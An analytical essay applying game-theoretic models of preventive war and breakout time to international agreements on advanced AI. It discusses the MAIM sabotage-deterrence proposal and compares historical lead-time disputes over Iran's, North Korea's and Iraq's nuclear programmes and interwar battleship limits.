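Suppose two states, A and B, divide something worth 1 in every period. A would have a 0.6 chance of winning all of it in a war today, but only a 0.2 chance after B's breakout, which will succeed before the next period. A war would settle the matter permanently and reduce each side's payoff by 0.1 per period. Both states know all this. Each values a payoff in the next period at 0.9 of the same payoff now (a discount factor of 0.9). In a long-run average, the current period therefore has a weight of 0.1 and all later periods together have a weight of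 0.9.

If A attacks now, its average payoff is:

0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5

If A lets the breakout happen, B can offer it at most the whole stake in the current period. After that, B has to give A only what A could get by fighting from its weaker position, which is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. A's average payoff is therefore at most:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

A attacks, although both states would prefer a permanent split of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. B would get only 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 from the war.

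The figure of 0.19 assumes that B sets the terms after its breakout, but peace would fail even if B were more generous. After the breakout, B could get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 by fighting, so A would not believe a promise to take less. A could therefore expect at most 0.3, which would raise its average to 0.37, still below 0.5.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for this kind of failure. Written as averages per period, bargaining breaks down if:

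0.9 × (what B can secure next period) − (what B can secure now) > 1 − (what A and B can each secure now, added together)

The left side measures the shift in power, and the right side measures the losses the two states avoid by not fighting. In the example, the left side is 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.33 and the right side is 1 − (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.2. The shift is too large and too fast for the avoided losses to offset it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and concludes that the commitment problem in particular creates a significant risk of war before any state has built superintelligence.

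### What the extra time is good for

Now suppose that B's breakout will take four periods, and that A's chance of winning a war stays at 0.6 until it succeeds. A receives 0.6 of the stake in the meantime. It can negotiate for three periods and attack in the fourth if the talks fail, which gives it an average of:

0.271 × 0.6 + 0.729 × 0.5 ≈ 0.53

Negotiating first is slightly better for A than attacking at once, even if the talks never had a chance. A loses nothing by negotiating because it can still act afterwards.

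Lead time can also replace trust once the two states have settled. Suppose B accepts 0.4 of the stake and agrees to stay four periods away from the forbidden capability. If B cheats and A notices in time, A attacks and B gets 0.3, so B does better by complying. A doesn't need to trust B's promises about how it would behave after a breakout, because A can prevent the breakout. The commitment problem returns if breakout time falls below the time A needs to detect, confirm and respond.

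A settlement therefore has to preserve the lead time as well as divide the stake. If B kept working during the agreement, A would face the original choice in the fourth period and would attack.

The result is different if B's power grows gradually. Suppose A's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.2 in four equal steps. B can then keep the peace by giving A the whole stake for four periods and 0.3 afterwards, for an average of 0.54. A accepts this at the start and again at every later step, because fighting becomes a worse option over time. But B ends up with the forbidden capability, so an agreement meant to prevent superintelligence fails even though the peace holds.

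Powell describes a related result for concessions that are themselves a source of power, such as strategic territory. As long as each concession shifts the balance of power only a little, the states keep bargaining and never fight. Bargaining can break down if one concession shifts the balance sharply, as when a state gains control of a mountain pass. Raising the permitted ceiling on AI could have either effect. A small increase might slightly improve every party's models, or it might let one party automate its research, and nobody knows in advance which increase would allow that automation.

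### Whether longer is always safer

The calculation for the three periods of talks assumed that A knows exactly when B will finish. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, drop that assumption. In their model, one state can invest in nuclear weapons while another monitors it imperfectly. Without a deal, the observer waits until the weapon seems imminent and then attacks. Chance determines when the programme advances and when the observer finds out, so the model produces surprise successes, crises over suspected progress and possibly wars based on a mistake. Wars in the model occur only before the programme succeeds, because afterwards the observer offers terms that the newly armed state accepts.

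In the example, if A expects the talks to fail, a 3% chance that B finishes unnoticed in the next period is enough to make attacking now the better choice. If A sees a 40% chance of reaching a settlement in that period, it can accept a risk of nearly 13%. For each additional percentage point of risk, the chance of a settlement must be about four points higher for A to keep waiting.

Waiting also weakens A's position if B uses the time to protect itself. If B disperses its chips or hardens its sites so that A's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.55 in the next period, A should attack at once unless it thinks the talks have at least a 26% chance of success. An early attack may also be easier because the programme has fewer sites and nobody has copied the finished weights yet. But the evidence is weaker at that stage, and B may not be attempting a breakout.

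A long stand-off may also end in an attack because, as Powell argues, a state may find it more expensive to deter its rival indefinitely than to try to eliminate the threat. In the example, peace gives A only 0.1 more per period than war. If surveillance and forces on alert cost A more than this each period, A prefers to attack even though B has done nothing new.

#### How a violator can use talks to stall

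A violator may negotiate only to gain time. In a later paper (2018), Bas and Coe find that deals to stop a nuclear programme are most likely when the programme is rudimentary or seems close to success, and less likely in between. Sanctions are enough to enforce an early deal, but a late deal depends on the threat of immediate conflict and still has to offer the proliferating state more. A state that expects a generous late offer will therefore refuse an early one and continue its work.

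A state can use a short breakout time to bargain. Carnegie Endowment (2018) describes how a weaker state can threaten to acquire a weapon to obtain concessions from a stronger one. The threat works only if the weaker state can reassure the stronger one that it will show restraint after receiving them. A party to an AI agreement could try the same tactic by building chips or training staff up to the agreement's limits, then asking for higher ones.

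A government's statements about its intentions won't show whether it is stalling, because sincere and insincere governments would both say whatever gets them the best terms. Fearon argues that a signal is informative only if sending it would hurt an insincere state more than a sincere one. Switching off declared chips during the talks would meet this test, because a violator would lose the time it hoped to gain, while a government that wanted a settlement would lose only some commercial revenue. The shutdown wouldn't stop work at hidden sites, and the other side would need a way to check that the chips were off.

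#### Attacks on states that have complied

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in "Known Unknowns" (*International Organization*, 2014), question how far the commitment problem alone explains preventive wars. They point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a state's decision to invest in weapons. A rival that could see the investment clearly could deter it by threatening to attack. War therefore depends on uncertainty. A state may invest because it hopes to escape notice, and its rival, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence.

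In the example, suppose A has to decide now and doesn't know whether B is attempting a breakout. Waiting gives A 0.6 if B is complying and at most 0.19 if it is not. Attacking gives A 0.5 in either case. A therefore prefers to attack once it thinks the probability of a breakout is above about 24%. If its estimates are accurate, about three quarters of the attacks it makes just above that threshold would hit a complying state. If A expected better terms after a breakout, averaging 0.37, the threshold would be 43%.

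Mistaken attacks are more likely when war harms the attacker less. If A lost only 0.05 per period from war, it would attack at a probability of about 14%. Debs and Monteiro similarly conclude that more effective preventive wars are more likely to hit states that are not building weapons. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* covers more than ten military strikes on nuclear programmes, many of them against officially peaceful facilities under international safeguards. Accepting inspections didn't protect those facilities, though the attackers may have been right about the owners' intentions.

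Better monitoring is a more promising way to prevent both breakouts and mistaken attacks. If B gets 0.9 from a successful breakout, 0.3 if A catches it in time and 0.4 from complying, B does better by complying when the chance of being caught is above about 83%. In Gan's game the threshold was only 32%, because being caught left the violator much worse off. However, Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, summarising Bas and Coe's work, says that sabotage and better intelligence may encourage some states to seek weapons while discouraging others.

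In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether slow progress is safer. Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which states don't know how capable their rivals' systems are or how those rivals intend to use them. A faster and more transparent race might give them a shared understanding sooner. Brundage replies in effect that speed is the danger, because competitors in a hurry neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on a faster race also being more transparent, but competition gives states a reason to hide what they have. Her concern still applies to any long pause, since years of uncertainty about a hidden project would give a nervous government many occasions to attack.

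#### Crises in which both sides fear being second

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), thought arms control should make war less likely, less destructive if it happened, and less expensive to prepare for. Having fewer weapons did not necessarily serve those aims. If a reduction left each side's remaining forces more vulnerable, either might attack in a crisis for fear that the other would attack first. Schelling applied this idea to total disarmament in a 1962 essay. Countries would still know how to make weapons, so a crisis could start a race to rearm, and disarmament would be stable only if a small head start gave little advantage.

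Powell shows that a first-strike advantage creates the same commitment problem as a rapid breakout. A state that negotiates gives its rival the chance to strike first, and Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain that this amounts to a large and sudden shift in power. If war destroys a tenth of the stake and the states are patient, no peaceful bargain is stable when a state's chance of winning is more than about 11 percentage points higher if it strikes first than if it strikes second.

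AI agreements could easily create an advantage to striking first. Suppose two states keep a few large data centres idle so that they can restart development if the other cheats. These data centres deter cheating, but they are large, fixed and known to the other side's inspectors. In a crisis, whichever state destroyed the other's data centres first could restart development alone. Spreading the reserve over many sites would reduce the temptation to attack but give inspectors more places to monitor.

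### What an attack buys

The example treats war as a permanent solution. Leventoğlu and Slantchev object that the standard theory doesn't explain how fighting could solve the commitment problem without destroying one of the states. Their objection is especially strong for a raid on AI infrastructure, because such a raid usually leaves the violator with its engineers, its knowledge and a stronger motive to continue.

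Suppose A loses as much by attacking as before, but the attack only delays B. A gets 0.6 in each period of the delay, and then B completes its breakout and sets the terms. A four-period delay gives A an average of 0.17, less than the 0.19 it could get by accepting the breakout. The attack has to delay B by at least five periods to be worthwhile. If A uses sabotage instead and loses only a fifth as much, a three-period delay is enough. A could also attack again later if it could find what B had rebuilt.

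The length of the delay depends on what the attacker destroys. These estimates are inferred from the construction and production times of recent commercial projects and assume that the violator has no spare facilities.

| Target | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Data centre under construction | The building time already spent, up to about 15 months for a gigawatt site |
| Working data centre and its chips | 4 to 15 months to rebuild, or longer if replacing the chips takes longer |
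| Power or cooling equipment only | Days to years, depending on spare parts |
| Chip factory | None for a training run on existing chips, otherwise 21 months or more |
| Unfinished training run | The work since the last undamaged copy of the weights |
| Finished weights | None if a copy survives, otherwise another training run |

A violator can rebuild a data centre and replace its chips at the same time, so the slower task determines the delay. Replacing 500,000 H100-equivalents would take about seven months at Huawei's 2026 output, compared with 33 months or more for a state without chip factories. Destroying chips therefore delays a violator most when it can't easily buy or make more, and an agreement that limits chip production would lengthen the delay.

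Spare capacity at other sites can almost eliminate the delay an attack causes. If an attacker destroyed one of its rival's ten similar data centres, the rival would lose a tenth of its computing power and anything stored only there.

An attack during the main training run could destroy a large stock of chips and set the violator back by months. An attack the day after the run ended would destroy the same chips, but the violator might already have a copy of the weights elsewhere, and running the model takes far fewer chips than training it. An observer who waits until success seems imminent, as in Bas and Coe's model, is therefore taking a risk. Even the developers can't be sure how close they are, so an outsider could easily wait too long.

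### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage already restrains the leading AI powers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt formerly ran Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.

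Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state trying to build superintelligence alone would threaten its rivals, because it could either lose control of the system and endanger everyone or keep control and dominate them. Its rivals would therefore disable the project before it succeeded, and a state that expected this would not make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues think this stand-off doesn't need lengthy treaty negotiations, only for each side to recognise that they can sabotage each other.

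They describe a ladder of increasingly severe attacks:

1. Spies collect information about the project.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the training run, for instance by corrupting data or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy those sites.
5. The attacker threatens targets unrelated to AI or widens the conflict.

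Hendrycks and colleagues expect the lower steps to suffice in most cases. A state could try to escape the threat by putting its data centres deep underground, but they estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and cost several hundred billion dollars. A site like Colossus 1, which took 131 days to build, would take roughly 13 to 22 months, giving rivals more time to discover and sabotage the project.

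States would also have to maintain the stand-off. Hendrycks and colleagues want them to agree on what each step of the escalation ladder means, build large data centres far from cities and leave them unfortified. They compare this restraint to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which kept both superpowers vulnerable to retaliation. They also want inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services, and think AI systems could eventually do this without revealing secrets.

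They reject a voluntary moratorium because they think states would break any treaty without verification and the threat of force. MIRI's draft agreement also keeps force as a last resort, so the disagreement is mostly about whether governments should first agree on what is forbidden.

#### Can a rival see enough?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in "Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem" (*AI Frontiers*, 2025) that states may not be able to observe each other's progress reliably. They could miss a breakthrough or attack over one that hadn't happened. Karl Mueller, a contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, also expects outsiders to have trouble following progress precisely.

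*Superintelligence Strategy* relies mainly on espionage to watch rival AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues say that spying on most AI companies would take only an unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging service, and that the threat of sabotage would also give states leverage to demand inspections. The claim about spying is plausible for today's companies but less convincing for a secret government project whose staff don't use commercial messaging. The paper also calls for much better security to keep model weights away from terrorists, which would make spying harder for foreign intelligence services too.

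#### Where is the line?

A threat deters only if the other side knows what would trigger it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that defining these thresholds is an open-ended problem that technical work alone can't solve. They do identify one especially dangerous activity, AI research that proceeds without human involvement, which they call an "intelligence recursion". They think a state attempting this at full speed would probably lose control.

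But companies can hand over research to AI systems a little at a time, and each step may seem too small to justify an attack. Similarly, in the gradual version of the A and B example, A prefers a concession to a war at every step, until B has everything it wanted. A line based on something measurable, such as the size of a training run, would be easier to enforce, although it might prohibit harmless work and become outdated.

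Brundage distinguishes attacks that enforce well-defined standards from preemptive strikes, which he thinks result partly from the lack of such standards. On that view, an agreement would make the threat of sabotage more credible. Each side would know in advance what it could do without being attacked, and an attacker could point to a rule its rival had accepted.

#### Would sabotage stay limited?

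Hendrycks and colleagues propose to control escalation by starting with covert cyberattacks, which leave few signs and can look like ordinary technical failures. But a government that mistakes sabotage for a software bug has no reason to be deterred, and will fix the problem and continue. It might also mistake a real bug for sabotage and retaliate.

In Fearon's account of the Russo-Japanese War, Japan knew in 1904 that its army was stronger than Russia believed, but explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely. Russian leaders therefore remained overconfident and refused to compromise. States with cyber weapons face a similar choice. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage the other to be common knowledge, but a state that reveals how it can break into a data centre lets its rival fix the vulnerability. The state can announce that it is willing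 to attack, but it cannot prove that the attack would work without revealing its method.

Mueller also argues that a state under attack can't credibly threaten to retaliate if it can't tell who was responsible. Even when it can tell, he thinks a threat to damage the attacker's AI sector in return would probably be too weak a deterrent, so the state would have to threaten something worse. The two sides may then reach the higher steps of the escalation ladder sooner than either intended. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics in "AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option" (*AI Frontiers*, 2025), which defends the strategy by comparing it with the alternatives. That defence is strongest when the alternative is an unrestricted race, and weaker when it is an agreement that would use the same threats with clearer rules.

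#### Is falling behind so dangerous?

In another chapter of the volume edited for RAND and Perry World House, Fearon disputes the premise that a lead in AI would let one nuclear power dominate another. To escape retaliation, the leading state would have to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop every one from reaching its target. Thousands of things would have to work the first time, without a realistic test beforehand. The rival could respond with decoys, submarines or bombs hidden in advance. Fearon concludes that fear of a rival's superweapon doesn't justify a preventive attack.

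If Fearon is right, the shift in power is much smaller than in the first example. If A's chance of winning fell only from 0.6 to 0.55, accepting B's breakout would give A about 0.51 even on B's terms, and A would have no reason to attack. But Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear could still start a war. Fearon also says he has no considered view on AI systems that act against everyone's interests, so his argument offers little reassurance to a government that fears losing control of AI more than losing to a rival.

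Mueller has a different reason to doubt that sabotage is inevitable. China might be content to let American companies develop the technology first, then steal or copy their results and try to put them to use faster. It would then gain more from spying on American projects than from sabotaging them.

He also lists reassurance, along with defence and retaliation, as a way to prevent an attack. A threat to attack violators works only if states that comply can expect to be left alone. In the example, B gets 0.4 if it complies and A doesn't attack, and 0.3 if A attacks. If B thinks A will attack whatever B does, complying also gives it 0.3, so it has nothing to lose by attempting a breakout, however good A's inspectors are.

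## What lead time bought in earlier arms-control disputes

In formal models, extra lead time can end in either a settlement or an attack. Four historical disputes, three over nuclear programmes and one over battleships, show what governments did with it. The estimates of lead time don't all measure the same thing, because some cover only the time needed to produce enough material for a bomb and others the time needed to finish a weapon.

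### Iran

An Iranian exile group exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, and Western leaders announced in September 2009 that they had found a second plant, at Fordow. American estimates of Iran's lead time varied enormously over the next two decades:

| Date | Estimated lead time | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| August 2006 | five to eight years | first weapon |
| Before the 2015 deal | two to three months | uranium for one bomb |
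| Under the deal | 12 months | uranium for one bomb |
| March 2023 | 10 to 15 days | uranium for one bomb |
| May 2025 | probably less than a week | uranium for one bomb |

The 2006 figure was the US military's working assumption. According to The Washington Times (2006), the Bush administration felt little urgency about air strikes because of it. The United States and its partners spent the following years on talks, sanctions and sabotage, while Iran expanded from a first cascade of 164 centrifuges to about 19,000 centrifuges. They reached a settlement only when Iran was months from having enough uranium for a bomb.

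The nuclear deal gave Washington a year to respond if Iran cheated, but the United States left the deal in May 2018. Brookings (2019) attributes the decision to President Trump's determination to keep a campaign promise, and says Iran's leaders were certain to reject the demands that followed. Breakout time was then still estimated to be at least a year. The Irish Times' *How long would it take Iran to build a nuclear bomb?* noted it could fall to about three months if Iran reassembled its centrifuges.

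Iran kept to the nuclear deal for another year after the United States withdrew, as Matthew Bunn of Harvard told PolitiFact, and then exceeded the limits one at a time rather than rushing for a bomb. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) says the early breaches appeared calibrated to gain leverage. USIP's *Timeline* dates the breach of the 300 kg limit on enriched uranium to July 2019, the return to 20% enrichment to January 2021 and the first enrichment to 60% to April 2021.

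In February 2022, Iran International's *US Officials* reported that some former American officials thought a breakout time below six months would leave Washington unable to respond. Iran's breakout time was already shorter than that. Yet for more than three years Iran did not build a bomb, and no government launched airstrikes on its enrichment plants. In 2023, when breakout time was under two weeks, the United States still judged that Iran had not decided to make a weapon, according to USIP's *JCPOA Five Years Later*. Breakout time measures a state's capability, and in those years it was a poor guide to Iran's behavior.

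Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to hold a sixth round of talks. The United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. Iran's breakout time had been under two weeks for about two years, so it can't by itself explain why Israel attacked when it did. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% had grown, and Israel said Iran was approaching a point of no return. An attack had also become less risky, because in 2024 Israel had damaged Iran's air defences and badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that Iran relied on for retaliation.

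The bombing badly damaged the plants but left much of the uranium in Iran. Associated Press' *Iranian official says US ‘maximalist’ demands stall face-to-face talks* (2026) puts the amount believed to be buried under the damaged sites at 440 kg. If all of it is enriched to 60%, it is enough for about nine bombs with 25 kg of uranium-235 each. Enriching it to weapon grade, with the leftover uranium at 20%, would take only about 62 SWU per bomb, compared with about 5,000 from natural uranium. A single hidden cascade of 174 advanced centrifuges, delivering five SWU a year each, could enrich enough for one bomb in about four weeks. Iran would first have to dig out the uranium and have a working cascade, and would still have to build the weapon after enrichment.

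The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, while negotiations were under way, according to Iran. Washington and Tehran declared a truce in April, but it didn't last. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, says fighting resumed 15 days after another ceasefire in June. In mid-November, Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026) described the conflict as paused but unresolved.

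*Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran* (Weiss, 2026) describes a proposal by Pakistan and Qatar that would let Iran enrich uranium to 3.67%, the 2015 limit. Iran would dilute its 60% enriched uranium and readmit inspectors in return for $6–9 billion of its frozen funds and an end to the American naval blockade. Report.az's *Baghaei* (2026) reported that Iran's foreign ministry denied discussing enrichment limits. Foreign Minister Araghchi thought a fair solution was possible but ruled out sending the uranium abroad, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran’s FM sets red line on enriched uranium* (2026).

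Araghchi also asked what use an agreement would be if the other side broke it two months later and the war resumed. In the usual commitment problem, a stronger state doubts the promises of a rising one, but after the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018, Iran had at least as much reason to doubt American promises as the United States had to doubt Iran's.

### North Korea

In 1992, IAEA inspectors found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. They asked for access to two suspected waste sites, and in March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the spring of 1994 it removed about 8,000 spent fuel rods from its Yongbyon reactor. The rods contained enough plutonium for perhaps five or six bombs, and North Korea could have extracted it within months. American intelligence thought North Korea might already have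 enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

The Clinton administration used the time to prepare sanctions, reinforce its troops and plan an attack. Fuhrmann recounts that William Perry, the defence secretary, later said the government had been prepared to risk a war. Officials were confident they could destroy Yongbyon, but feared that North Korea would retaliate with a devastating attack on South Korea. Former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang in June and restarted talks, and the two governments signed the Agreed Framework in October.

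North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant under inspection and stopped building two larger reactors. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two modern power reactors, the first due in 2003. The freeze lasted eight years. The largest lasting benefit of the agreement was that North Korea never completed the two larger reactors, which could eventually have produced plutonium for dozens of bombs a year.

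However, the 8,000 rods stayed under seal at Yongbyon, so North Korea was never more than months from several bombs' worth of plutonium. Republicans critical of the agreement won control of Congress weeks after it was signed, and some oil deliveries came late. Builders poured the first concrete for the new reactors only in August 2002. Meanwhile, North Korea had secretly begun acquiring uranium-enrichment technology, partly from Pakistan.

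American intelligence agencies concluded in 2002 that North Korea had a serious enrichment programme, and US officials confronted the country about it in October. The United States and its partners stopped oil shipments to North Korea in November. North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras in December and expelled the inspectors at the end of the month. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

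North Korea broke out openly, and everyone could follow its first steps. It later said that it had finished reprocessing the rods by the end of June, six months after it expelled the inspectors. Governments were still arranging six-country talks when that window for a response closed, and the first round began two months later, on 27 August. The United States had spent the first half of the year invading and occupying Iraq, and neither South Korea nor China wanted a confrontation with the North.

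North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006, 45 months after the inspectors left. Diplomats had used some of the extra time to secure a statement in September 2005 in which North Korea agreed in principle to give up its weapons. But the parties soon disagreed over when it would receive a power reactor and over American financial sanctions. Reiter (2006), in *Preventive War and Its Alternatives*, suggests offering North Korea a pledge not to invade in exchange for substantial concessions on its weapons. The United States had already declared in the 2005 statement that it had no intention of invading, and North Korea still tested, but a declaration of intent is weaker than a binding pledge.

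### Iraq

Iraq had openly declared its Osirak reactor, which France supplied for peaceful purposes and the IAEA inspected. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium and destroyed it in an air strike on 7 June 1981. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have produced several bombs, but Fuhrmann concludes that Iraq was not on the verge of building any. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and France would probably have cut off its fuel if inspectors had found Iraq diverting it.

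Israel therefore attacked when Iraq probably still needed several years to build a bomb. It had reasons not to wait. Bombing a working reactor could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad, and Begin faced an election three weeks later that he thought he might lose.

The attack destroyed the reactor without ending Iraq's nuclear ambitions. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer uses Iraqi sources to argue that it triggered a secret weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult route. According to the Modern War Institute, Saddam committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money. Braut-Hegghammer finds that ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability, despite gross inefficiency. Nobody knows whether Saddam would have started a weapons programme later without the attack, so the evidence that the attack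 intensified his efforts is stronger than any estimate of the time Israel gained or lost.

Other governments badly underestimated Iraq's secret nuclear programme. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash project to turn uranium from inspected research-reactor fuel into a bomb by April 1991. It would probably have missed the deadline, but outsiders learned of the project only in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

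American aircraft bombed Iraq's known nuclear sites during the 1991 war. Some sites survived because, as Fuhrmann notes, the United States didn't know they existed or didn't know where they were. UN inspectors found the larger programme after the ceasefire and dismantled it. If Saddam had not invaded Kuwait, other governments might well have learned of his programme too late.

That surprise contributed to the opposite mistake in 2002. In October, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq could have a weapon within a year if it obtained weapon-grade material abroad, but would otherwise need until 2007 to 2009. They based their case partly on Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes, which analysts at the Energy Department thought were for rockets. On 7 March 2003, the head of the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and the chief UN weapons inspector asked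 for months more to finish his work. The United States and its allies invaded 13 days later.

American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Even under the mistaken prewar estimate, there was enough time to continue the inspections unless Iraq bought material abroad. The Bush administration did not want to wait. After the September 2001 attacks it was far less willing to tolerate uncertainty about Saddam, and removing him had been official American policy since 1998.

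### Battleships between the wars

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. It capped each new battleship at 35,000 tons and largely stopped construction for ten years. A second treaty extended the pause through 1936. Leaving required two years' notice, which Japan gave on 29 December 1934.

Because a battleship took about four years to build, two years' notice gave the other powers about six years before they would face a new Japanese battleship. The first ships begun after the limits expired took the following times:

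| Ship | Construction began | Entered service | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| *King George V* (Britain) | 1 January 1937 | 11 December 1940 | 47 |
| *North Carolina* (United States) | 27 October 1937 | 9 April 1941 | 41 |
| *Yamato* (Japan) | 4 November 1937 | 16 December 1941 | 49 |

The notice was public, but Japan had already started preparing. Its naval staff had asked for designs for the *Yamato* two months earlier. Japan had also built cruisers with six-inch guns that its shipyards could later replace with eight-inch ones, as they did in 1939 and 1940. When the other naval powers asked in February 1938 whether it was building battleships above the old limit, Japan refused to say. The *Yamato* was almost twice the permitted size, and American naval intelligence underestimated the size of both the ship and its guns until late in the war.

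Britain and the United States made fairly good use of the time. Britain began two battleships on the first day after the limits expired. By the time the *Yamato* entered service, the two countries had completed five new battleships between them, although Japanese aircraft had sunk one, the *Prince of Wales*, six days earlier. The United States could have been better prepared, but during the Depression it had not built all the ships the treaties allowed.

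The United States built up its navy in response to Japan's build-up, but this did not prevent war. Congress approved a large naval expansion in July 1940, and Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of American strength in 1941 to about 30% in 1944. The expected decline gave Japan a reason to fight early, and the American oil cutoff in the summer of 1941 made that reason much stronger. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor with aircraft carriers nine days before the battleship *Yamato* entered service. Carriers soon proved more important than the battleships whose tonnage diplomats had argued over for two decades.

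Domestic politics and the war in China mattered more to Japan's departure than the notice period did. Naval officers who resented the treaty ratio had prevailed over those who thought Japan couldn't win a building race. Right-wing and naval extremists had also shot two prime ministers, which discouraged politicians from defending the treaties. Two years' notice couldn't change these conditions, and negotiations during those years failed when Japan demanded an equal fleet.

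### Did more time make a settlement more likely?

This table runs from the shortest estimated lead time to the longest. If long lead times led to settlements, the settlements should be near the bottom.

| Decision | Estimated lead time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2025 | less than a week | attack |
| Iran, 2013–15 | two to three months | settlement |
| North Korea, 1994 | months | settlement |
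| North Korea, 2003 | months | successful breakout |
| Iran, 2018 | about a year | United States left the deal |
| Iraq, 1981 | probably several years | attack |
| Iraq, 2003 | five to seven years without foreign material | invasion |
| Japan, 1934 | about six years | failed talks, then rearmament |
| Iran, 2006 | five to eight years | sanctions and slow diplomacy |

Both settlements came when the other side had only months of lead time left. That timing fits Bas and Coe's theory of nuclear deals, in which a state whose programme is close to success can get better terms. It may also mean that governments with years to spare postponed the hard bargaining. Either way, long lead times did not produce settlements by themselves.

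The settlements did create time afterwards. The Agreed Framework kept North Korea's plutonium production frozen for eight years, and the Iran deal kept breakout time near a year for more than three years. In both cases, a new American president took a harder line than the one who had made the deal. North Korea was cheating in 2002, so the United States had a good reason to confront it, but had no plan for stopping the reprocessing if the agreement collapsed. In 2018 the United States left the Iran deal even though Iran was complying with it.

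Alliances mattered too. South Korea's vulnerability helped protect North Korea from attack in 1994 and again in 2003, when its lead time was far shorter than Iraq's. Israel could act alone against Osirak, but in 2025 it needed American bombers to do serious damage to Fordow.

For an AI agreement, the most worrying comparison is with North Korea in 2003. The first round of six-country talks began eight months after North Korea expelled inspectors. A violator that could post-train an existing model in one to eight weeks would finish long before talks like these began. A military response can come much sooner, as in Iraq that March, but only if a government already has its forces in place.

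Four disputes can't show how often lead time produces a settlement. Historians remember these four because something went badly wrong or nearly did, and the set leaves out states that quietly gave up a weapons programme. The cases also influenced one another. Iraq's hidden programme affected the judgement of 2002, and the invasion of Iraq drew attention away from North Korea. The four cases do show that an attack can happen even when the lead time is several years, and that a state can stay days from a bomb's worth of uranium for years without making a bomb.

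### Statistical studies of attacks on nuclear programmes

Larger samples reduce the problem of relying on famous cases, though attacks are too rare to remove it. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Serious consideration included a cabinet minister arguing for a strike in private or a government asking another for help with one.

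They found that attacks and serious plans to attack were more likely when the two states had fought each other, when the target was highly autocratic, and when the states' foreign-policy interests diverged. The estimated effect of past violent conflict was 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006 (p = 0.005). Fox and colleagues reproduced this result in 2020 using the original data and code, which rules out a calculation error but doesn't test whether the list of cases is complete.

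In an article for Good Authority before the 2025 attacks, Fuhrmann and Kreps noted that only two attacks since 1941 had come in peacetime, both by Israel, on Iraq in 1981 and on Syria in 2007. They suggested that the lack of a direct war between Israel and Iran made an attack on Iran less likely. That condition no longer held by June 2025, because the two countries had exchanged missile and air strikes in 2024. The June attack is therefore compatible with their theory, though the theory could not have predicted its date.

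Unlike earlier studies, Bas and Coe argue that a programme's progress, and what intelligence agencies believe about it, explain most outcomes. In 219 cases summarised by Chicago Policy Review, the likelihood of a peacetime attack was about 6% when success seemed less than four years away and 1.9% when it seemed further off. States were more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack in the first group. These rates imply fewer than 13 attacks in total, so reclassifying one or two events could change the comparison considerably.

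The two explanations are compatible, since hostility may determine which programmes a government considers attacking and progress may determine when. Neither dataset can show how many states never started a programme because they feared an attack. Intelligence estimates are also partly political, and a leader who already wants to attack may encourage analysts to estimate a short breakout time.

Attacks on nuclear facilities have caused only modest delays. Of 16 between 1942 and 2007, the peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme somewhat, while the wartime ones were less successful because attackers often missed or didn't know where the important sites were. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that bombing can also drive a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

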